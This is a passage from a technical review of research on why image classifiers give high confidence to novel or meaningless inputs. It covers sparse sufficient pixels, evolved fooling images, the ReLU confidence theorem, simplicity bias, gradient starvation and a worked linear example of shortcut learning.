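| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

On ImageNet, an Inception network trained on 10% of the pixels alone reached 71.4%, against 77.5% for the standard network on complete pictures.

The fourth column is weaker evidence than Carter and colleagues take it to be. They treat it as proof that the chosen pixels hold valid statistical signals about the class. But they chose the pixels, even in the test pictures, by running the first network on the complete picture and keeping the pixels that supported its answer. The choice therefore carries information about that answer, which a new network might learn to use. They used the predicted class rather than the true one, so the choice could not reveal the correct label where the first network was wrong. Still, randomly chosen pixels gave only about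 50%, and picking the better ones required a network that had already seen the whole picture.

The third column does not have this problem if it is read as a result about confidence. Networks trained only on complete photographs were, on average, slightly more confident about the nearly empty pictures than about the originals. The choice of pixels mattered, since the same networks' accuracy fell to 10% on randomly chosen pixels. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels chosen for one ResNet18 to another that differed only in its random starting point, the second network's accuracy was only 26%. Different networks evidently learn different small patterns, and a softmax-based detector would accept a picture as familiar if it contained a pattern its own network had learned.

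Averaging several networks made the sufficient sets larger, as did dropping random pixels during training and testing. Dropping pixels lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal pictures by about one point but raised it by five on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones. A network trained to resist adversarial alterations still classified images with high confidence from sparse, meaningless pixels.

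### Images evolved to fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already asked what images a classifier would accept if they did not have to come from photographs. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and, for each class, keeps the image with the highest confidence so far. One version changed individual pixels, and another changed a small program that draws the image. Such programs tend to produce regular shapes and repeated patterns.

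Within 200 rounds, both versions produced images that a handwritten-digit network classified with a median confidence of 99.99%, though the images did not look like digits. An ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, its median confidence was only 22%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Images from the drawing programs reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as the network's confidence on natural photographs.

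The evolved images often contained features characteristic of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The search rewarded only features that separate one class from the others, so the rest of the image did not have to resemble the object. Removing some copies of a repeated element usually lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network added up local evidence regardless of whether the parts formed an object.

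Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the fact that discriminative networks model $p(y \mid x)$ rather than the inputs themselves. Such a network divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region for each class can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. An image deep inside a region gets high confidence however little it resembles those training images. Nguyen and colleagues expected a model that also estimates $p(x)$ to be harder to fool, but could not test this on ImageNet with the generative models of the time.

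Adding the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own failed for digits, even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, but the new network had partly learned to recognise the style of the drawing programs. It put 45 of 70 recognisable images from such programs into the "fooling" class.

Researchers found these images by searching for mistakes, so they provide little evidence of how often a network will be confident about a novel input that someone happens to photograph.

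### Why confidence tends to 1 far from the training data

Finding such inputs for ReLU networks requires no search. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the network arbitrarily confident.

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(t, 0)$, so it is either off or passes its input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The possible combinations of on and off units therefore divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are

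$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

where $V$ and $a$ depend on the region. Flat boundaries enclose each region, which makes it convex: a straight line that leaves it cannot come back.

Now take an input $x$ and follow the ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows. The ray can enter each region only once, and there are finitely many of them, so from some point on it stays in the same region for ever. Write $v_k$ for the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$. On this last stretch

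$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

Each logit is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $v_k^\top x$. If $k$ is the class with the steepest upward slope, its probability is

$$p(k \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)^\top x \,+\, a_j - a_k}}$$

Every $(v_k - v_j)^\top x$ is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows. The probability therefore tends to 1 whatever the offsets $a_j$ are, though some offsets require a larger $\alpha$ to bring it close to 1.

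Suppose the slopes are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", with offsets of 0 and 1. The gap between the logits is $0.2\alpha - 1$. If the ray is already in its last region, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.31 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 30$, even though the input has not become more like a cat.

The proof applies only to networks built entirely from piecewise linear operations, such as convolutions, skip connections, ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling. It doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. It also requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, since they could then share the probability however far the input is scaled. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a trained network. "Almost any input" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly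 for the steepest slope, which have zero volume.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of making a classifier less confident, only means going further along the ray to reach the same confidence. For the maximum logit and the energy, the result depends on the slopes. If the steepest slope is positive, the largest logit grows without limit, and both scores make the input look more and more familiar. If all the slopes are negative, both scores eventually flag the input. The Mahalanobis distance eventually flags it in both cases. The last-layer features also move along a straight line, and they must keep changing, because otherwise all the logits would have a slope of zero. Their distance to every class mean therefore grows without limit.

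### Why ordinary novel pictures are different

A photograph cannot go arbitrarily far along such a ray because its pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the values in a picture of an airplane are no larger than those in a picture of a cat. Each picture lies on some ray from the origin, but usually not far enough out for the theorem to imply anything about the network's confidence. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images.

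They multiplied random noise by increasingly large numbers until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images were invalid because they had pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. After the researchers clipped the values to that range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% in every case. Scaling and clipping noise can therefore produce valid images with high confidence, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

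Results on real novel pictures were much less extreme. The next table gives the results for Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, in percent. The last column is for a second network, which they also trained to give all classes equal probability on noise images they had adjusted to make it as confident as possible.

| Input | Mean confidence, ordinary training | FPR@95, ordinary training | FPR@95, with noise training |
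|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 94.9 | – | – |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 78.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| Random noise | 82.5 | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |

The ordinary network was less confident about real novel pictures than about familiar ones, but the difference was too small to make it a good detector. Training on noise almost eliminated the errors on noise and helped greatly with house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It made practically no difference for CIFAR-100 or classrooms. High confidence far from the training data and failure to detect a new class in an ordinary photograph therefore seem to be separate problems.

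## Networks that use only the simplest of several features

A classifier can also miss a new object in an ordinary photograph because its output depends on only one property of the picture, though several often predict the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works except on polar bears, and shape works almost always but needs a more complicated rule. They built datasets to test whether a trained network combines such properties, and found that it can rely on the simplest one and ignore all the others, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

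### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Shah and colleagues treat each input coordinate, or each block of pixels, as a feature. They measure its simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. Their artificial data have a positive and a negative class and two main kinds of feature:

- A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. A single threshold at zero separates the classes.
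- A $k$-slab feature has $k$ separate bands of values that alternate between the classes, so the boundary needs $k-1$ pieces. In a 3-slab feature, for example, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones are split equally between the two ends. The best single threshold gets 75% of the examples right, and two thresholds get them all.

One dataset had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and another had a five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features. In each dataset, any one of the 50 features was enough to classify every example correctly. A random rotation of the data ensured that no feature coincided with a single input number.

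For a version with images, they placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class showed a 0 above a car, and the other showed a 1 above a truck. The digit replaces the linear feature, and the vehicle replaces the slabs. Nobody counted the boundary pieces for these pictures, so the digit is called "simple" only by analogy, though the analogy is plausible.

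### Shuffling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by replacing one feature of each test example with its value from another random example and leaving everything else unchanged. Shuffling the digits, for instance, puts about half of the cars below a 1. A network that uses only the digit then drops to 50% accuracy, while a network that ignores the digit does as well as before. They also compared the logits before and after shuffling, because a feature can influence the logits without changing the predicted class.

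The table gives the AUC, which here measures how well the logits rank one training class above the other. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. (It comes from the precision-recall curve and is not the AUROC of a novelty detector.)

| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest feature shuffled | AUC, all others shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
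| 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Car or truck | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover small fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks for the artificial data, and four standard image classifiers for the pictures. Shuffling all the complex features at once left the logits essentially unchanged. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one.

The networks could learn the complex features. With the linear feature removed and the same number of training examples, they reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. A GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. Changing the optimiser, activation function, dropout rate or scale of the starting weights made no difference, and neither did using other pairs of digits and CIFAR-10 classes. However, a network first trained on slabs alone could still rely partly on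 them after further training with the linear feature present.

### When the simplest feature is less accurate

In a harder test, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy. For 10% of the examples, its value lay between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, so this feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, each of which still predicted the label perfectly. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes and chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each size.

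The networks classified between 94.0% and 94.9% of new examples correctly, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. They had relied on the linear feature, which was the only one that could not classify every example.

The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, more than the linear feature allows. They must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples, much as the networks of Zhang and colleagues memorised random labels, although a single slab would have classified all of them. A stronger penalty on large weights stopped the memorising, but the networks still did not learn the slabs, and their accuracy stayed at 95% on both training and new examples.

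### Ensembles and adversarial training

Averaging the outputs of several networks often improves accuracy. It helped when all the features were 5-slabs, because networks with different starting weights relied on different slabs. Single networks classified about 75% of new examples correctly, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. But when the data combined 7-slabs with a linear feature so noisy that it allowed only 75% accuracy, every network relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so an ensemble of ten also scored 75%.

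Adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples altered to make it fail, did not remove the bias either. Shah and colleagues used ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slabs with wide gaps. A classifier using all 20 features could withstand any alteration of Euclidean length below about 0.62, and one using only the 5-slabs could withstand alterations up to 0.30. When trained against alterations of length up to 0.25, the larger networks became perfectly robust by combining several 5-slabs, and shuffling the 7-slabs had no effect on them. At lengths of 0.30 and above, the networks would have needed the 7-slabs, but training failed and accuracy was 50%.

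Shah and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks also ignored the vehicles in the digit-vehicle pictures. (The accuracies they print for shuffled vehicles are about 50%, which would imply the opposite. That column is probably mislabelled, since it gives similar values for ordinary networks, which their other experiments show to be unaffected by the vehicles.)

### Confidence when the features disagree

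Ideally, a classifier would be confident only if the digit and the vehicle indicated the same class. But when the vehicles were shuffled, so that many pictures combined a digit from one class with a vehicle from the other, the networks' logits stayed about the same. A 0 above a truck therefore gets about the same softmax and energy scores as a 0 above a car. Shah and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias may cause detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities to fail.

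This worry is reasonable, but the experiment recombined familiar halves and included no new objects. A network that gives the same output for cars and trucks could still give a different output for a frog. The experiment also tested only the output. The features may still encode the vehicle, and a distance-based score computed from them could detect it.

### What the theorems prove

Shah and colleagues' mathematical results apply to networks with a single hidden layer. The data have one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. The analysis assumes small random starting weights, many training examples, and gradient descent on the first layer only. After a fixed number of steps, the network almost certainly classifies nearly all new examples correctly. Its weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor that grows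 roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. The slab weights have hardly changed because the slab coordinate has the same average in both classes, so the first steps don't move these weights in a consistent direction.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for a much larger family of datasets. They assumed that the features are independent within each class, that exactly one feature (the linear feature) separates the classes with a single threshold, and that at least one other feature separates them with a more complicated boundary. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the output of a network with infinitely many hidden units depends only on the linear feature, however many other features there are.

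The theorem also assumes that the linear feature separates the classes by a gap of at least 2, while on any other single feature the classes come within 1 of each other. The simplest feature therefore has the widest gap of any single feature, although many of the others combined could separate the classes more widely. The theorem does not cover a simple feature with a narrow gap, but Shah and colleagues state that their own result holds in that case.

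Both theorems assume that a straight boundary can separate the classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop this assumption but require very small starting weights and a slightly smoothed ReLU. They prove that early in training each hidden unit either lines up with one of a few directions or stays too small to matter. The data determine these directions, and adding hidden units does not add more of them.

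Their result about late training is narrower, covering only data in four clusters arranged like the ends of a cross, with positive examples at two opposite ends and negative ones at the other two. As training continues without limit, the share of the weights that point in any other direction shrinks to nothing, so the bias gets stronger. The proof relies on an assumption about how a network with four hidden units behaves, which Tsoy and Konstantinov supported with simulations and partial arguments but did not prove.

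They then looked for the same effect in a ResNet-18. They paired each of the ten digits with one CIFAR-10 class and trained the network on the combined pictures. At intervals during training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's last-layer features to identify the photograph's class in pictures where the digit and photograph no longer matched. The classifier's accuracy never rose much above 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone, and it fell by about eight percentage points between epochs 64 and 256.

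The information about the photographs was still present, however. When Tsoy and Konstantinov removed the penalty on large weights, the linear classifier kept its accuracy but needed weights about 50 times as large. They explain this by the features for the digits having grown much faster than the rest. The Mahalanobis score rescales directions according to how much they vary, so it might still detect the weaker features, but they did not test novelty scores.

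### A projection test on real photographs

Shah and colleagues could shuffle features because they had built them into the data. Ordinary photographs do not come with a list of features, so Morwani and colleagues looked for directions instead. Let $P$ be a projection that keeps only a few directions of the input. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, they formed

$$\tilde{x} = P x_1 + (I - P)\, x_2$$

which takes the chosen directions from $x_1$ and everything else from $x_2$. If the network uses only the chosen directions, it should give $\tilde{x}$ the label of $x_1$. They speak of simplicity bias if, in addition, a separate network can classify well from the directions that $P$ removes.

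In this test, Morwani and colleagues passed each picture through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which they left unchanged. They then trained a small network with 100 hidden units on the ResNet's 2,048 features rather than on pixels, and took the chosen directions from the small network's first-layer weights. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a two-class version of it. Accuracies are in percent.

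| Dataset | Directions kept | Normal accuracy | Mixed inputs, label of $x_1$ | Mixed inputs, label of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| Digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 |

A few of the 2,048 directions nearly determine the label. (The 62.5% for Waterbirds is probably close to chance, because the dataset has many more landbirds than waterbirds.) New networks trained without those directions also reached high accuracy, so the first network had not used all the useful information.

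This is weaker evidence for a preference for shortcuts than it may seem. Any linear classifier with two classes depends on a single direction, the difference between the two weight vectors, and one with ten classes depends on at most nine directions. The test also does not show whether a direction in the features of a trained ResNet-50 represents the bird, the water or a mixture of both.

Replacing everything outside the chosen directions usually left the predicted class unchanged, but it changed the logits by 25% to 39% of their size. A score based on the level of the logits might therefore respond to properties that hardly affect the predicted class.

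### How far the result carries over

The clearest results come from data in which a nearly perfect simple feature appears alongside much harder ones. For the pictures, the comparison is not quite even because the digit is more reliable as well as simpler. The digits allow essentially perfect classification, while GoogLeNet misclassified almost 5% of the vehicles. The noisy linear feature is better evidence that simplicity can outweigh accuracy, but 7-slabs are an unusually awkward alternative.

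Shah and colleagues present the link to real photographs as a conjecture. The link requires shortcuts to be simpler than core features. This is plausible when the shortcut is a blue background and the core feature is the shape of a bird, but it isn't necessarily true in general.

The Waterbirds network of Kirichenko and colleagues still recognised most of the birds on plain grey, which suggests that the bias is milder in practice. A network that ignored birds as completely as the other networks ignored vehicles would have failed. The Waterbirds network's earlier training on ImageNet may explain the difference, since networks first trained on slabs also kept some reliance on them.

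Natural photographs may also contain many patterns of similar simplicity, more like the dataset made entirely of 5-slabs. This would fit Carter and colleagues' observation that two networks with different starting weights relied on different small sets of pixels. These experiments, from 2020 to 2024, used convolutional, recurrent or small fully connected networks, so they do not show how strong the bias is in vision transformers.

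### Training models to differ

If ordinary training always leads to the simplest feature, one remedy is to train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same one. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, minimise

$$\sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(h_k)$$

where $R(g_i)$ is the classification loss of model $i$ and $h_k$ is the $k$-th training input. The gradient $\nabla g_i(h_k)$ records how the model's highest class score responds to each part of that input. The second term is large when two models respond to the same parts in the same way, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

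They tested this on collages of four images, one each from MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. In training, all four images predicted the label. In each test set only one of them did, so a model that ignored that image would score about 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each test set, in percent.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
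|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, ordinary training | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 models, diversity penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 models, diversity penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained with only that image predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

With ordinary training, all 32 models relied on the digit. With the penalty, some models learned each of the other images, though not quite as well as models that had no other feature to learn. Most models did well on only one test set, so the method divides the features among models rather than producing one model that uses them all.

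The gains on natural photographs were much smaller. In Biased Activity Recognition, a benchmark where the background predicts the activity in training but not in testing, the penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. A simple penalty on large logits reached 67.0%, so diversity probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On PACS, which tests object recognition in an unfamiliar visual style such as sketches, the best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

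In both cases Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its score on the test pictures, which is not possible in ordinary use. They argue that some outside information is needed, because a classifier that recognizes backgrounds fits the training pictures just as well as one that recognizes activities. As a check, they applied the models chosen on PACS to a different photo collection. The area under the curve for detecting horses and people there rose from 74.6% to 79.7%, so the choice did not depend only on chance features of the PACS test pictures.

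Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, work on a single network instead. They attach a small extra classifier to an early layer and train it to predict the labels from the features there. Then they train the layers below it until the extra classifier does no better than chance, which erases the features it had used. Repeating this leaves room for more complex features in the later layers. They report relative improvements over competing methods of 3.2% on Biased Activity Recognition and about 11% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong. Since the simplest feature is sometimes the right one, they use validation images to decide how much to erase. For Biased Activity Recognition, they took these images from the training set in one setting and from the test set in another.

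## Why training prefers shortcuts and noise: a worked linear example

Simplicity bias, the preference for an easy boundary over a complicated one, does not explain why a classifier would rely on a shortcut when a single threshold on the core feature would classify every training example correctly. Even linear classifiers, which can only draw straight boundaries, do this. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to simplicity as a general explanation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Two properties of ordinary training help to explain this reliance on shortcuts. An example contributes almost nothing to training once the classifier is confident about it, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights.

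### Confident examples stop contributing

Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a classifier with a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class. The margin of an example, $m = y f(x)$, is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with confidence. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. For each example, gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$r\, y\, \nabla_\theta f(x), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

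The residual $r$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. If a shortcut quickly brings most examples to a margin of 6, the residual on those examples is 200 times smaller than at the start. They then give a weaker training signal for every feature they contain, including the core feature. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) proves more generally that a group's gradient vanishes along with its residuals, as long as the output's sensitivity to the weights stays bounded.

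*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class, another appears in only some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strengths.

One illustration uses points in a plane that form two crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could separate the crescents with a narrow gap, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, a penalty on large weights and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

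Their formal definition compares solutions at the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights, and it relies on an approximation for weak coupling. The "features" in the theorem are directions calculated from the network's responses to the whole training set, and they need not match properties such as colour or shape.

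In Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis, hidden units with very small starting weights grow independently at first, because $r$ is close to 0.5 for every example. They start to affect each other, and so compete, only when the scores are large enough to change $r$.

Starvation alone would not prevent a network from learning the core feature later, because the exceptions, where the shortcut and the label disagree, still have large residuals that it could learn from. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports a possible case of this. In its one-layer models, gradients from examples that followed a shortcut remained almost exactly opposed to gradients from those that contradicted it when the data were strongly unbalanced. In two-layer models this conflict faded, which the paper connects with better generalisation, although an end to the conflict did not guarantee it. Whether a network learns the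 core feature depends largely on whether doing so is an easier way to fit the exceptions than memorising them.

### Why gradient descent favours small weights

If one straight boundary separates the training classes, infinitely many do. The cross-entropy does not settle the choice, because multiplying the weights of any separating classifier by a large number brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which boundary gradient descent approaches. For a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x$ and a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

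$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, and

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of $\hat w$. An example's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by $\|w\|$, so the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. This is why $\hat w$ is called the "maximum-margin solution".

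This happens because $r$ shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. An example with a margin of 5 has about 2.7 times the residual of one with a margin of 6. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 12, and the ratio rises to 7.4. As the weights keep growing, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and eventually they alone determine the direction of the weights.

Convergence to the final direction is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from it shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving the distance can require squaring the number of steps $t$, whereas the loss falls like $1/t$. The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. It is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, changes the preference.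 Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam's preference is similar to gradient descent's, and *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that Adam's preference depends on the learning-rate schedule.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It closely resembles a model that Puli and colleagues analysed. A linear classifier has 100 training examples, each with three kinds of feature:

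- The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1.
- The shortcut feature is +4 or −4. Its sign agrees with the label in 90 examples and disagrees in the other 10, the exceptions.
- The noise features are 1,024 independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 0.36.

Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about 1,024 × 0.36 ≈ 369. The dot product of two different noise vectors is typically about 12 in magnitude, so the calculation treats them as orthogonal. A real random draw would change the results slightly. Weights that point along one example's noise vector then affect only that example's score, which is a simple form of memorising. Raising a margin by $q$ in this way adds $q^2/369$ to the squared length of the weights.

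Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The classifier can achieve this in several ways:

| Solution | Calculation | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1² | 1.00 |
| Noise alone | 100 × 1²/369 | 0.27 |
| Shortcut, with the exceptions memorised | 0.25² + 10 × 2²/369 | 0.17 |
| Best combination of all three | see below | 0.115 |

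Of these solutions, only the core feature alone works on all new inputs, and it needs the largest weights. Memorising all 100 examples takes a weight vector with about a quarter of the squared length. In the third row, a shortcut weight of 0.25 gives the 90 ordinary examples a margin of 1 but leaves the exceptions at −1, so the noise weights must raise each exception's margin by 2 to bring it to 1.

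To find the best combination, let $a$ be the core feature's contribution to the margin and $s$ the size of the shortcut's contribution. The noise must supply $1-a-s$ for an ordinary example and $1-a+s$ for an exception. The squared length to minimise is therefore

$$a^2 + \frac{s^2}{16} + \frac{90\,(1-a-s)^2 + 10\,(1-a+s)^2}{369}$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $a = 0.12$ and $s = 0.58$. The noise contributes 0.31 to the margin of each ordinary example and 1.46 to the margin of each exception. All 100 training examples have a margin of exactly 1, so the training scores don't show that the classifier has learned the ten exceptions differently.

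The same preference appears in the gradient. In the first step from zero weights, all the residuals are equal, and the shortcut's contribution to an ordinary margin grows 12.8 times as fast as the core feature's. This factor is 4 × 4 × 0.8, where 0.8 is the net agreement between shortcut and label. Later, the exceptions have the largest residuals. A step that uses only the ten exceptions, with equal residuals, corrects them mostly by memorising their noise. For every 10 units that it adds to their margins through the core feature, it adds 160 by reducing the shortcut weight and 369 through each exception's own noise.

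On new inputs, the memorised noise only adds random variation to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The average margin is 0.12 + 0.58 = 0.69 when the shortcut and label agree (the terms shown are rounded), and 0.12 − 0.58 = −0.46 when they disagree. The classifier therefore gets nearly all new inputs right when the two agree, but only about 0.4% of the exceptions, where they disagree. If 10% of new inputs are exceptions, its overall accuracy is 90%, although the core feature alone would have given 100%.

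Repeating the calculation with features of other sizes shows how much the result depends on them:

| Core size | Shortcut size | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | New inputs right, shortcut agrees | New inputs right, shortcut disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no shortcut | 0.21 | – | 81% | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 93% | 59% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.58 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.70 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
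| 4 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.21 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A stronger shortcut reduces the core feature's contribution, much as in gradient starvation. But the classifier makes errors even without a shortcut, because noise is an easy way to fit the training set. Adding the shortcut raises overall accuracy from 81% to about 90%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on new data from the same source.

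In the last row, the core feature is as strong as the shortcut, and the problem disappears. A deep network is more complicated because training also determines how strongly the extractor responds to each feature, as it does for the digits in Tsoy and Konstantinov's combined pictures.

### Novel inputs in the example

Suppose an input from a new class has a core feature of 0 but a familiar shortcut of +4 or −4, like an unknown object on a familiar background. Its score has an average size of 0.58, close to the 0.69 of an ordinary familiar input and above the 0.46 of a familiar exception. The classifier therefore usually assigns higher confidence to the novel input than to the exception. If the novel input also lacks the shortcut, its score is near zero.

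If a detector used the size of the score to measure familiarity, it would have an FPR@95 of 90% and an AUROC of 0.65 on novel inputs that have the shortcut. On novel inputs without the shortcut, its FPR@95 would be 4%. The detector would respond mostly to a missing shortcut rather than to a missing core feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues observed something similar in a trained network. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained the network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, while the digit matched it in only 75%. When they removed the digit from a test picture and kept only the colour, the network's output had an entropy of zero, meaning it was completely confident. The result suggests that a shortcut alone can produce full confidence, but it is weak evidence for starvation, because colour predicted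 the training labels better than the digit did.

A detector that checked the core feature directly would flag the value 0, because every familiar input has +1 or −1. The example has no learned feature extractor, so it cannot show whether a deep network would preserve that difference.

### Noise makes the shortcut worthwhile

If we remove the noise features from the example, the classifier stops using the shortcut. An exception's margin is then $a - s$, which must be at least 1, so any reliance on the shortcut would require a larger core weight. The smallest weights therefore use the core feature alone. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this holds however rare the exceptions are. A shortcut saves weight only if the classifier can fit the exceptions with little added weight.

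They offer a more general account of why real data provide one. When they fitted maximum-margin classifiers to fixed random features of handwritten digits, without any shortcut, larger training sets required larger weights. They found the same with CIFAR-10, and suspect that larger sets contain more unusual examples, though they do not prove this. It follows that fitting only the exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting everything. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for the whole set, in both cases without the shortcut. For a shortcut of size 1, and under conditions that make the task easy, they prove that the shortcut's weight $w_s$ satisfies

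$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, enough to make a typical exception's margin negative. If $\kappa$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

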